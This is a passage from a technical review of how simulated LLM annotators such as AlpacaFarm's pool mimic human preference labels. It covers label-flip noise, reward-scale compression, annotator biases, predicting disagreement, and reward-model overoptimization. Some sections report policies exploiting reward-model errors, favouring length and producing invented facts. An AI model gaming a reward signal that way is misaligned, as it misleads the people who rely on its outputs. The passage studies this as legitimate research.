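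Tuning a simulator to a known result is normal, and the simulator can still be useful, but the evidence for it has to come from results not used in the tuning. The timing of PPO's peak is a candidate. The published sweep used only best-of-n sampling, and PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both human and simulated labels. This evidence is not fully independent, though, because Dubois and colleagues tuned PPO's settings separately for the two kinds of labels.

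The sweep also raises a problem for their suggestion that people's variability is part of the reason human labels lead to overoptimization. With 17.5% of labels flipped, the simulated labels should already have varied slightly more than human ones, but overoptimization had not appeared. Perhaps people vary more on the training pairs than on the test pairs. Or perhaps human labels contain errors that do more damage than random flips, so the simulation needed extra noise to have the same effect. In that case, some of the 25% noise would represent the effect of those errors rather than inconsistency.

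There is also no single amount of noise at which overoptimization begins. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found it both with and without flipped labels. They replaced human annotators with AlpacaFarm's seven-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences, and trained reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters to imitate it. A small reward model can apparently make enough mistakes to cause overoptimization even when every label is correct. The lowest flip rate that causes overoptimization therefore depends on the models and the amount of data as well as on the annotators.

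Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of labels, because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. Taken literally, this confuses disagreement with error, since an error rate of about 15% would be enough to produce 25% disagreement. But their simulated annotator always preferred the higher-scoring answer before flipping, so flipping raised its variance from 0 to about 0.33. That is close to the variance of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, although the same flip rate overshoots it in AlpacaFarm's own simulation.

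### Flips compress the reward scale

Flipping a quarter of the labels keeps every preference probability between 25% and 75%. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula turns each probability p into a gap between two scores, ln(p / (1 − p)). The largest gap it can learn from these labels is therefore ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Pool's preference for A | Best-fitting gap | Preference after 25% flips | Best-fitting gap after flips |
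|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 100% | No limit | 75% | 1.10 |

Weak preferences lose about half of their gap, and strong ones lose much more. The difference between a 90% and a 99% preference shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.2. The reward model can still learn that a good answer beats a mediocre one, but the labels provide much less evidence for scoring an excellent answer far above a good one. These figures describe what a reward model would learn from unlimited data. A real one may exceed the limit of 1.1 by memorizing individual labels.

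Accuracy may not reveal the effect of label noise on a reward model, because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random in several preference datasets and found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30 to 40% of labels were wrong, although the noise did affect the models' confidence.

The scale of the rewards does matter for PPO, because if the differences between scores shrink and the penalty for moving away from the SFT model stays the same, the penalty has more influence. Dubois and colleagues settled on a penalty coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, and note that suitable values depend on this scale and on when training stops.

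Extra noise explains the direction of this difference but probably not its size. In the simple model where all pairs are equally hard, human labels with q = 0.73 give a typical gap of 0.99, and the noisy pool's labels with q = 0.65 give 0.62. That would justify reducing the coefficient by a factor of about 1.6, but the actual factor was ten. Researchers can't simply take a penalty that works well in simulation and use it in an experiment with people.

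### Four times as many labels

Flipping also makes each label less informative. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 60% preference is real. With 100 unflipped labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the preference is two standard errors from 50%. Flipping 25% of the labels reduces the measured preference to 55%, so the researcher needs 400 labels to bring the standard error down to 2.5 points and reach the same confidence.

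More generally, a researcher who knows ε can recover the original preference from the flipped one:

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Any sampling error in p′ grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε). Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, keeping the same precision takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many:

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.7 |
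| 17.5% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 35% | 11 |

These multiples hold for close pairs. When one response is preferred 90% of the time, flipping 25% of the labels raises the number of labels needed about ninefold, because labels on such a pair hardly vary before flipping.

By this measure, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy training labels carry about as much information as 2,500 unflipped labels from the pool. The noisy labels cost $60, while 2,500 unflipped ones would cost $30, even though flipping makes each label cheaper. The extra cost is acceptable in a simulation meant to be as noisy as people.

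Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They correct the training objective for a known flip rate, and prove that the error in the model's parameters is at most proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. At ε = 0.25 the first factor is 2, so n has to be four times as large to give the same bound.

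Simulated experiments show roughly this pattern. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels it considers unreliable. Its relative error was 0.178 with no labels reversed and rose to 0.285, 0.398 and 0.612 when 20%, 30% and 40% were reversed. Multiplying 0.178 by 1 / (1 − 2ε) gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.89. The formula is close at 20% but overestimates the error at 40%, perhaps because the method gives less weight to some of the reversed labels.

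Losing three quarters of the information need not ruin the trained model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the model may move from its starting point. The logarithm makes this growth very slow. If M is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 2,500 lowers the improvement by only about 8%. The law also held in their experiments with noisy labels.

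The number of labels, M, has a larger effect on how far it is safe to optimize. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in step with ln M, since raising it further risks overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, K is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow in proportion to M. If flipping is equivalent to losing three quarters of the labels, the safe value of n also falls to about a quarter, for example from 64 to 16. This rough extrapolation from their result suggests why enough flipping could bring overoptimization into the range that AlpacaFarm tested.

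### Uniform flips and close calls

AlpacaFarm flips labels on easy and hard pairs at the same rate, while people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. In 1,000 pairs where only 1% of people would choose the worse answer, human labels would favour that answer about 10 times. Simulated annotators with the same preferences would favour it about 255 times after a random 25% of their labels were flipped.

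For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the β choice rule instead of random flips, making errors more likely when two answers have similar scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests both kinds of noise and also considers the score-dependent kind more realistic. Its annotators have the unusual task of judging which of two preferences is stronger.

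Instead of flipping labels, a simulated pool could get similar behaviour by halving the log-odds of each preference, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 2. A 60% preference would still fall to 55%, but a 99% preference would fall only to 91%, compared with 74.5% under flipping. Every gap in reward would halve, so the reward model would keep the relative sizes of the gaps. Unlike random flipping, this method requires the pool's probability for each pair, which takes repeated labels or access to the LLMs' own probabilities.

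Concentrating errors on close pairs doesn't necessarily make learning harder. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves a guarantee for labels flipped at a fixed rate and extends it to errors that cluster near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, as long as the noise rate stays within the same bound. When errors cluster there, more of the clear examples are labeled correctly, and those examples are the most useful for finding the boundary.

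Errors tied to the content of the answers are more worrying. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that train on their own synthetic data, distinguishes input-independent noise, which leaves the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, from noise concentrated on a model's existing mistakes, which reinforces them. Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore produce quite different models.

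The choice of noise can also favour some algorithms over others. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, which is true in AlpacaFarm but probably not for human annotators. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead trains a neural network to estimate the chance of a flip from the content of each pair. Comparing the two methods on uniformly flipped labels would give Chowdhury and colleagues' method an advantage it might not have on human labels.

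*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) shows what a richer simulation might look like, though it studies data annotation for research rather than RLHF. In its simulation, some items are inherently ambiguous, and some human annotators are consistently more reliable than others. Each item also has one difficulty that affects both people and machines, one that affects only people, and one that affects only machines. A preference simulator built this way would have several parameters to fit, whereas AlpacaFarm has a single flip rate. Fitting them would take more human labels per pair than the four Dubois and colleagues collected.

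## Do simulated annotators share people's biases and split on the same comparisons?

A simulator's labels can vary as much as people's do and still favour different kinds of answer, or vary on different pairs. Bias here means favouring a kind of answer, such as long ones. It is different from the bias score, which would not be zero even for a perfect replica of human annotators.

### Length and lists

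Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators preferred the longer answer about as often as crowdworkers did, 64% of the time compared with 62%. The simulated annotators preferred answers with lists somewhat less often, 63% of the time compared with 69% for crowdworkers.

People and simulated annotators can favour length at similar rates but on different pairs. If one annotator picks the longer answer 62% of the time and another picks it 64% of the time, and their choices are independent, they agree on only about 53% of pairs (0.62 × 0.64 + 0.38 × 0.36).

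The trained models provide a better check. A reward model that has learned to like length will select long answers, so human and simulated labels that teach the same preference should lead to answers of similar length. With best-of-n sampling, they did:

| Method | Average length with human labels (characters) | Average length with simulated labels (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before either | 278 | 278 |
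| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

PPO produced much longer answers with simulated labels, but that run also used a penalty ten times weaker, so the labels may not be the cause.

Longer answers are often better, so preferring them isn't always a mistake, but it can reward made-up facts. Asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied only that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a paragraph that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, and the one trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". AlpacaEval's documentation warns that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy, so a good simulator should reproduce this failing.

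Length can also make a simulator look better than it is. AlpacaEval's rule of always picking the longest answer, regardless of content, matches the human majority on 62.2% of pairs. That is more than three quarters of the way from the agreement rate of guessing to that of a crowdworker.

LLM annotators vary a good deal in how often they favor longer answers. Among pairs with a clear difference in length, AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 prompt chose the longer answer 60% of the time, AlpacaEval's chose it 68% of the time, and crowdworkers chose it 64% of the time. AlpacaEval advises against using evaluators that reach 70%. Its later version also adjusts win rates for length, which raised their correlation with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This adjustment makes sense for evaluating models, but a simulator should favor longer answers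 as much as people do.

### Answer order and the annotator's own model

LLM annotators also have biases that crowdworkers may not share. One is a preference for the first answer, which Dubois and colleagues countered by shuffling the order of the answers. If an annotator picks answer A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, then with shuffling it picks A 70% of the time overall, and position no longer helps either answer on average.

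Shuffling the order of the two answers matters most in evaluation. Both answers in a training pair come from the same SFT model in an arbitrary order, so even without shuffling, a preference for the first answer would mostly add noise. But if an evaluation always showed the reference model's answer first, that preference would lower every win rate. AlpacaEval notes that two earlier evaluators, from LMSYS and Aviary, did not shuffle.

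An LLM may also favour its own text or text from models trained on its output. AlpacaEval's documentation warns about this bias, and AlpacaFarm's results seem at first sight to show it. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators all use OpenAI models, and they gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79%, compared with 70% from people, and ChatGPT 61%, compared with 53%.

But the pool's labels also vary less than people's, and less noise moves every win rate further from 50%. Flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would raise their variance to the human level. That would lower GPT-4's win rate to about 72% and ChatGPT's to 59%, closing most of GPT-4's gap from the human win rate but only about a third of ChatGPT's. It would also raise the win rate of text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, from 24% to about 31%, close to the human figure of 33%. The rest of ChatGPT's gap could come from own-model bias or from qualities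 that crowdworkers missed. The reference model, text-davinci-003, also powers four members of the pool, so own-model bias could help both sides of these comparisons.

AlpacaFarm's training pairs largely avoid the problem of annotators favouring their own company's models, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. For evaluation, a researcher can use models from several companies as annotators and check whether each one favours its own company's models more than the others do.

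### Why more variability leaves a shared bias in place

Neither pooling simulated annotators nor flipping some of their labels reverses a preference they all share, because both leave it on the same side of 50%. Suppose one answer is short and correct, and the other is long and partly invented. 40% of people choose the long answer, while the simulated annotators in the pool choose it between 70% and 95% of the time, averaging 85%. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers that average to 67.5%, but with 21 such labels per pair, the majority would still choose the long answer about 95% of the time.

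Flipping labels also weakens the biases that the simulation gets right. Dubois and colleagues probably measured the 64% preference for length before flipping. If so, the training labels favoured the longer answer only 57% of the time, less often than people did. Best-of-n sampling still selected answers of a humanlike length, presumably because it depends on which answer scores highest, not by how much.

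Removing a shared bias requires either an annotator with the opposite bias or a change to the prompt. For example, AlpacaEval's developers reworded Aviary's prompt to reduce the annotator's bias toward longer responses.

### Equal variance on opposite pairs

A simulated pool can also match people's average variance while disagreeing on the wrong pairs. In the earlier example, 90% of people choose answer A in one pair and 50% in another, while the pool's rates are reversed. Suppose the first pair contains a correct and an incorrect sum, and the second contains two decent replies to the user who wants better handwriting. A reward model trained on the pool's labels would give both sums the same score and learn a strong preference between the handwriting replies, even though people are evenly split on them.

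Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use two measures that detect this. Let p be the share of people who choose A in a pair and p̂ the simulator's estimate of it. Variance here has its standard meaning, p(1 − p) for people and p̂(1 − p̂) for the simulator. The measures are

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across all pairs

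distributional alignment = average of |p − p̂| across all pairs

A variance correlation of 1 means the simulator's uncertainty rises and falls exactly in line with people's disagreement. For distributional alignment, lower is better despite the name, and 0 is perfect. The pool with the reversed rates scores −1 on variance correlation and 0.40 on distributional alignment.

Neither measure is enough alone. If 80% of people choose A in every easy pair and the simulator predicts 20%, the variances match even though the preferences are opposite. Distributional alignment detects that error but can miss a smaller one. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40, while the predictions are 0.40 and 0.33. The average error is only 0.07, yet the predictions identify the wrong item as more divisive.

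Both measures also depend on how many people label each pair. With five human labels per pair, a simulator that had the exact share of people preferring each response would have a variance correlation of only about 0.6 in a dataset where people split 90–10 on half the pairs and 60–40 on the rest. Its distributional alignment on an evenly split pair would be about 0.19. Chance in the human labels causes these limits, so a simulator looks less accurate on real data than it is.

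### Can an LLM predict which pairs divide people?

Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions in online posts, and HelpSteer2, in which several people compare the helpfulness of chatbot answers. From each they took 1,000 random items and 200 on which people were closely divided. The LLMs ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Some answered directly, some wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought), and some belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers. They ran each model with and without five labelled examples. The model either estimated the share of people who would choose a label, or named the most likely human label ten times, in which case the estimate was how often each label came up. These choices produced 60 settings.

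HelpSteer2 is the closest dataset to RLHF. These results are for stated shares without examples, averaged over the five model sizes:

| Method | Variance correlation, random pairs | Distributional alignment, random pairs | Distributional alignment, divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
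| ModernBERT, trained on human labels | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The variance correlations are low even after allowing for noise in the human labels. The highest with chain-of-thought, at any model size, was 0.23. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained to predict the share of human votes, could barely predict which preference pairs were divisive, although it reached 0.43 on hate speech. Disagreement about preferences may be harder to predict from the text than disagreement about hate speech.

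In the last column, a program that always answered 50% would score at most 0.17, because every divided pair has a minority of at least a third. All the LLM averages are worse than that. ModernBERT's 0.09 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that predicted a near-even split for every pair would do about as well on this subset, and ModernBERT's variance correlation suggests that it did something similar.

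Across all five datasets, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on divided items. On random items the results were mixed. Chain-of-thought helped the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons on divided items, so writing out reasoning is not harmful in itself. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion data where a reasoning model's prediction differed from an ordinary one's. In 85% of them, the reasoning model treated the guideline as something everyone would apply the same way, while the ordinary one took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with a single correct answer could well encourage this tendency.

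The choice between stating a share and sampling labels made an even bigger difference. Stated shares had the better variance correlation in 95% of comparisons and came closer to the human split on divided items in 98%. Sampling did better only at predicting the majority label. This counts against simulators such as AlpacaFarm, whose variability comes from drawing labels repeatedly, and favours drawing labels from an LLM's stated share instead. The test didn't quite match AlpacaFarm's procedure, though, because the sampled models had to guess the most likely human label instead of giving their own preference, which probably made their labels more uniform.

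On HelpSteer2, worked examples worsened the predictions' distributional alignment in all 15 comparisons, for both random and divided pairs. People agreed on four of the five examples in each prompt, so the models may have learned to expect agreement. AlpacaFarm's prompts also contain worked examples, and it would be worth testing whether they have a similar effect.

These models are from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better, but *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) still describes the same problem. LLM annotators can agree strongly with pooled human judgments while missing how much people disagree and in what pattern. The paper's method learns small corrections to the LLM's internal activations without changing its weights, and was tested on four LLMs and 14 benchmarks.

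*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the LLM itself to match the human distribution. Its training objective includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between two answers is

p × ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂))

If 70% of people choose A, the training loss is 0.02 for an estimate of 60%, 0.32 for 95%, and infinite for 100%. This strongly discourages the false certainty that a single LLM annotator tends to show. This kind of training can also add uncertainty to some pairs and not others, which uniform flipping can't do. It needs several human labels for each training pair, which most preference datasets lack.

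### When LLMs disagree with one another

Several LLMs together may find divisive items better than one LLM can predict them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen LLMs and the three authors, all doctoral students, used the same written instructions to decide whether each text fitted a category such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. The LLMs ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

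Nakamura and colleagues measure the LLMs' disagreement on a text with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of LLMs that label the text "yes". This is the chance that two labels, each from a randomly drawn LLM, will differ. In the seven studies where people agreed more reliably, it averaged 7.5% on texts where all three people agreed and 25.0% on texts where they split. In the other seven, the averages were 8.5% and 23.9%. Labels from a pool of these LLMs would therefore differ about three times as often on the texts that divided people.

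Nakamura and colleagues also found that LLMs matched a person less often when two other people disagreed about the text. In the more reliable studies, the match rate fell from 89% to 66%. But part of that fall is unavoidable, because nobody can match most people on a text that splits them evenly. The disagreement among LLMs is better evidence because the calculation uses the human labels only to sort the texts.

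These results seem to contradict the weak correlations on HelpSteer2 and in the study where students and LLMs compared answers from Anthropic's data, in which disagreement had a correlation of only about 0.1. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. People who classify a text disagree partly because the instructions are vague, and an LLM given the same instructions has the same difficulty. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer guide for one of the studies, Krippendorff's alpha between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent LLMs also agreed with people more. People may instead disagree on a preference pair because one likes detail and another likes brevity, which is harder to predict from the text alone.

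The measures also differ, and a threefold difference between two group averages is compatible with a lot of error on individual texts. The authors were the human coders, and they neither trained for the task nor discussed difficult cases, so a better-trained team might have disagreed on fewer texts. When they compared their labels with those of the original coders and subject experts on several studies, they found no systematic evidence that they disagreed with those coders and experts more than with each other.

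Crowdworkers also disagreed more on the difficult texts, although they matched the doctoral students less often than the LLMs did. This matters for RLHF because its annotators are often crowdworkers. A pool of strong LLMs could disagree on the same texts as careful readers do, yet fail to reproduce the errors that hurried readers make.

A pool of different LLMs is therefore likely to reproduce some of the disagreement over preference pairs that comes from ambiguous instructions, but there is much less evidence that it reproduces differences in taste.

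### People's inconsistency has a direction

Random flipping assumes that a person's mistakes favour neither side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked how consistently people rated similar items on a 100-point scale in two datasets, PRISM (ratings of chatbot answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a prompt is). They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

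The PluriHarms figure overstates error because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. But even for the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

In 44 of the inconsistencies in PRISM, a person gave different ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. For example, one annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% involved preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had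 in mind.

The errors in PluriHarms did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also change some close majorities, so leniency is unlikely to explain the whole 18.6%. But independent flips would not produce the correlation, which is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

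Suppose half of the annotators are consistent and 65% of them call a prompt harmful, while only 25% of the inconsistent half do. Overall, 45% call it harmful, so the majority label is "harmless". If a simulator starts from the consistent group's 65% and flips a quarter of the labels, 57.5% of the labels are "harmful". The majority label is then still "harmful", and no flip rate below 50% would change that. To reproduce the human result, the simulator must include some annotators who are both noisier and more lenient.

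Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a rating reflects a genuine preference. That matters less for simulation, because a simulator has to reproduce people's answers even when they have no opinion. Still, distinguishing genuine preferences from these non-attitudes helps in deciding where to add noise. All the inconsistencies on routine content in PRISM were non-attitudes, so a simulator might answer almost at random when two greetings differ only slightly. On contentious subjects, it might instead make its preferences depend on wording or context.

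Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that more complex statistical models could include separate parameters for each annotator. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the inconsistency, so they would not help a researcher identify these annotators in advance.

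### Imitating particular annotators

A simulator could reproduce stable differences between people by copying individuals. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried this with two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained their choices. In one, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they scored on a scale from −5 to 5 how closely two texts match in meaning.

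The annotators had recognisable habits, but these were hard to see in a single explanation. For the first dataset, a classifier given one explanation identified which of the four people wrote it 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it used the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A simulated annotator could therefore look plausible on each item and still fail to resemble the person across a whole dataset.

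Chen and colleagues compared several ways to imitate a person. They showed an LLM 50 of the person's past answers, a written value profile summarising those answers, or both. They also tried fine-tuning, which trained a separate small set of weights on several hundred of the person's answers.

Their own method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), starts from the fine-tuned model. It takes the target person's answer to an item, z⁺, and another person's answer to the same item, z⁻, and trains the model to increase

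1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]))

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the fine-tuned one, and β is a constant. This is the DPO objective with an unusual choice of losing answer, the other person's, which is less typical of the target but not wrong.

The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. For the last two columns, a second LLM guessed which of the four people each simulated answer most resembled.

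| Method | Same label, sentence task | Same score, paraphrase task | Right person, sentence task | Right person, paraphrase task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past answers | 47.2% | 29.2% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Value profile | 49.2% | 27.8% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 40.7% | 26.5% | 46.3% |
| Profile and examples | 54.5% | 41.5% | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
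| CAPO | 62.7% | 45.5% | 32.8% | 56.0% |

Written profiles barely helped with the labels, probably because a short description leaves out most of what makes a person's judgments distinctive. Examples worked better, and fine-tuning worked best on the sentence task. Much larger LLMs narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, particularly on the labels, but did not consistently imitate individuals better.

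CAPO made the explanations more recognisable but hardly changed the labels. Its training pairs for the sentence task always had the same label, so the model mostly learned how the person explains a choice. Because an RLHF simulator uses only the label, ordinary fine-tuning would provide nearly all the benefit. A version of CAPO for preference labels would need pairs of annotators who chose different answers.

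The fine-tuned model's 64% accuracy is about what you would get by using another annotator's label to predict a person's label. Cohen's kappa between two of these annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, which with three labels implies that they gave the same label roughly 60% of the time. Some of the model's remaining error must come from the person's own inconsistency, which a simulator should imitate but cannot predict.

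The method also needs a long history for each person. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 training labels came from at most 16 crowdworkers, an average of more than 600 each, so its data might be enough. But a researcher who has already paid for those labels gains from simulation only when new pairs need labelling. Chen and colleagues also caution that models of individuals need consent and should not be used to infer private traits.

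### Demographic groups

Varying simulated annotators by age, gender or education may be easier than giving each one a personal history, but a researcher would first want to know whether LLMs already favour some groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual people. It used four datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, and tested each model with three prompts.

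The differences between groups were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement ranging from 0.46 to 0.55. The favoured group also changed from one dataset to another. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Within each dataset, however, the three models generally agreed more with the same groups. Pooling the models would therefore keep any preference they shared, and a researcher could not assume that it would favour the same group on a new task.

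The strongest predictor of agreement between LLMs and people was how much people disagreed with one another about the text. As in Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of LLMs and people, some of this follows from arithmetic. An LLM that always gives the most popular label will match 90% of people on a text that splits them 90–10 but only half of them on an even split, even if it is equally certain of both labels. The result therefore doesn't show that these LLMs can identify which texts are divisive.

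An LLM can agree equally with two groups without representing the range of opinion within them. Brown and colleagues also reduced each characteristic to two categories, such as white and non-white, which could hide differences between smaller groups. They cite earlier research in which personas explained less than 10% of the variance in annotations, and LLMs with assigned personas expressed political opinions that varied significantly less than those of the population they were meant to represent. If the same is true of preference labels, a pool of demographic personas would still produce more uniform labels than a crowd of people.

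## Does human-like variability change the results of RLHF experiments?

In AlpacaFarm, the variability of the labels affected how far a method could optimize before its answers got worse. Dubois and colleagues trained models on labels from crowdworkers, from the pool with 25% of its labels flipped, and from one GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They then gradually increased the amount of optimization in three methods. They ran PPO for more steps and drew more answers in best-of-n sampling. They also used larger samples for expert iteration, which fine-tunes the SFT model on the winners of best-of-n sampling.

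With human labels and with the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept climbing. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising. A researcher with only the single-prompt results would have concluded that these methods can be optimized for much longer than they really can.

The GPT-4 labels would also have led researchers to choose the wrong method. Best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO with those labels, but when both methods learned from human labels, crowdworkers gave PPO a win rate of 55.1% and best-of-1,024 only 50.7%. Best-of-1,024 also takes far more compute to run.

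The human win rate may fall only slightly with best-of-n sampling. Dubois and colleagues report 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, which looks more like a plateau than a decline. This is still very different from the GPT-4 result, since generating 64 times as many answers did not raise the human win rate.

A more serious problem is that the judge changed along with the training labels. People evaluated the models trained on human labels, the pool without flips evaluated those trained on the noisy pool, and GPT-4 evaluated those trained on its own labels. Consistent labels may have prevented overoptimization, or the models may have kept scoring higher with GPT-4 after people would have started to notice a decline. Human judgments of the GPT-4-trained models at several stages would have settled this, but the paper reports them for only one stage, after 30 steps of PPO.

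### How noisy labels could make answers worse

Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels lead to a worse reward model, and that optimization then exploits its errors. GPT-4's labels vary so little that a reward model can imitate them easily.

It is plausible enough that noisy labels make a reward model worse, but a worse reward model doesn't have to cause a fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case. Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is its true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then

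s × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

where Var is the ordinary statistical variance. If X and Z have the same variance, half of any increase in the score is real. If Z has three times the variance of X, only a quarter is. But the fraction is always positive, so answers with higher scores are still better on average. This sort of error makes optimization less useful without ever making it harmful.

True quality can fall only if the reward model overestimates most among the answers it scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops improving the answers.

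Label noise could make such mistakes more common, because the reward model has weaker evidence about what people like and may learn patterns from wrong labels. Suppose it badly overrates one answer in 500 when the labels are clean and one in 50 when they are noisy. Best-of-64 sampling would then draw at least one of these answers on 12% of instructions with clean labels and 73% with noisy ones. On this account, noise makes an existing kind of failure appear earlier.

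### What does the pool add?

Dubois and colleagues also tested the flips and the pool separately, using best-of-n sampling. The variance of 0.38 in this table is the calculated value given earlier.

| Training labels | Variance | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt with 25% flips | 0.38 | Apparently, but weaker |
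| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

Most of the overoptimization came from the label flips. Without them, training on the pool produced no visible overoptimization, even though the pool's variance was more than twice that of the single prompt. Training on one consistent annotator with flips did seem to produce overoptimization, and adding the pool made it stronger.

Total variance doesn't quite explain the results either. The pool with 17.5% flips should have had a variance of about 0.39 and did not overoptimize, while the single prompt with 25% flips had a variance of 0.38 and apparently did. If total variance were all that mattered, adding random flips to a single prompt would work as well as the pool and cost less.

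One possible reason is that annotators in the pool disagree mostly about close pairs, where choosing the less popular answer does little damage. Random flips also reverse labels on obvious pairs, so they might harm a reward model more than the same amount of disagreement between annotators.

Chance is another possible reason, because the comparison of flip rates used one reward model per rate, and reward models trained on the same data can behave quite differently. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical labels, changing only the random seed. Some of the five overoptimized, but the one with the highest error on held-out labels did not. One curve per flip rate is therefore weak evidence about exactly where overoptimization begins.

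If the only aim is to make a reward model fail in roughly the way it does with human labels, flipping some of a single simulated annotator's labels may be enough. The main reasons to use the pool of annotators are that it adds some variation without lowering the agreement rate much, and that its judgments don't depend entirely on one prompt.

### How much does the ranking test show?

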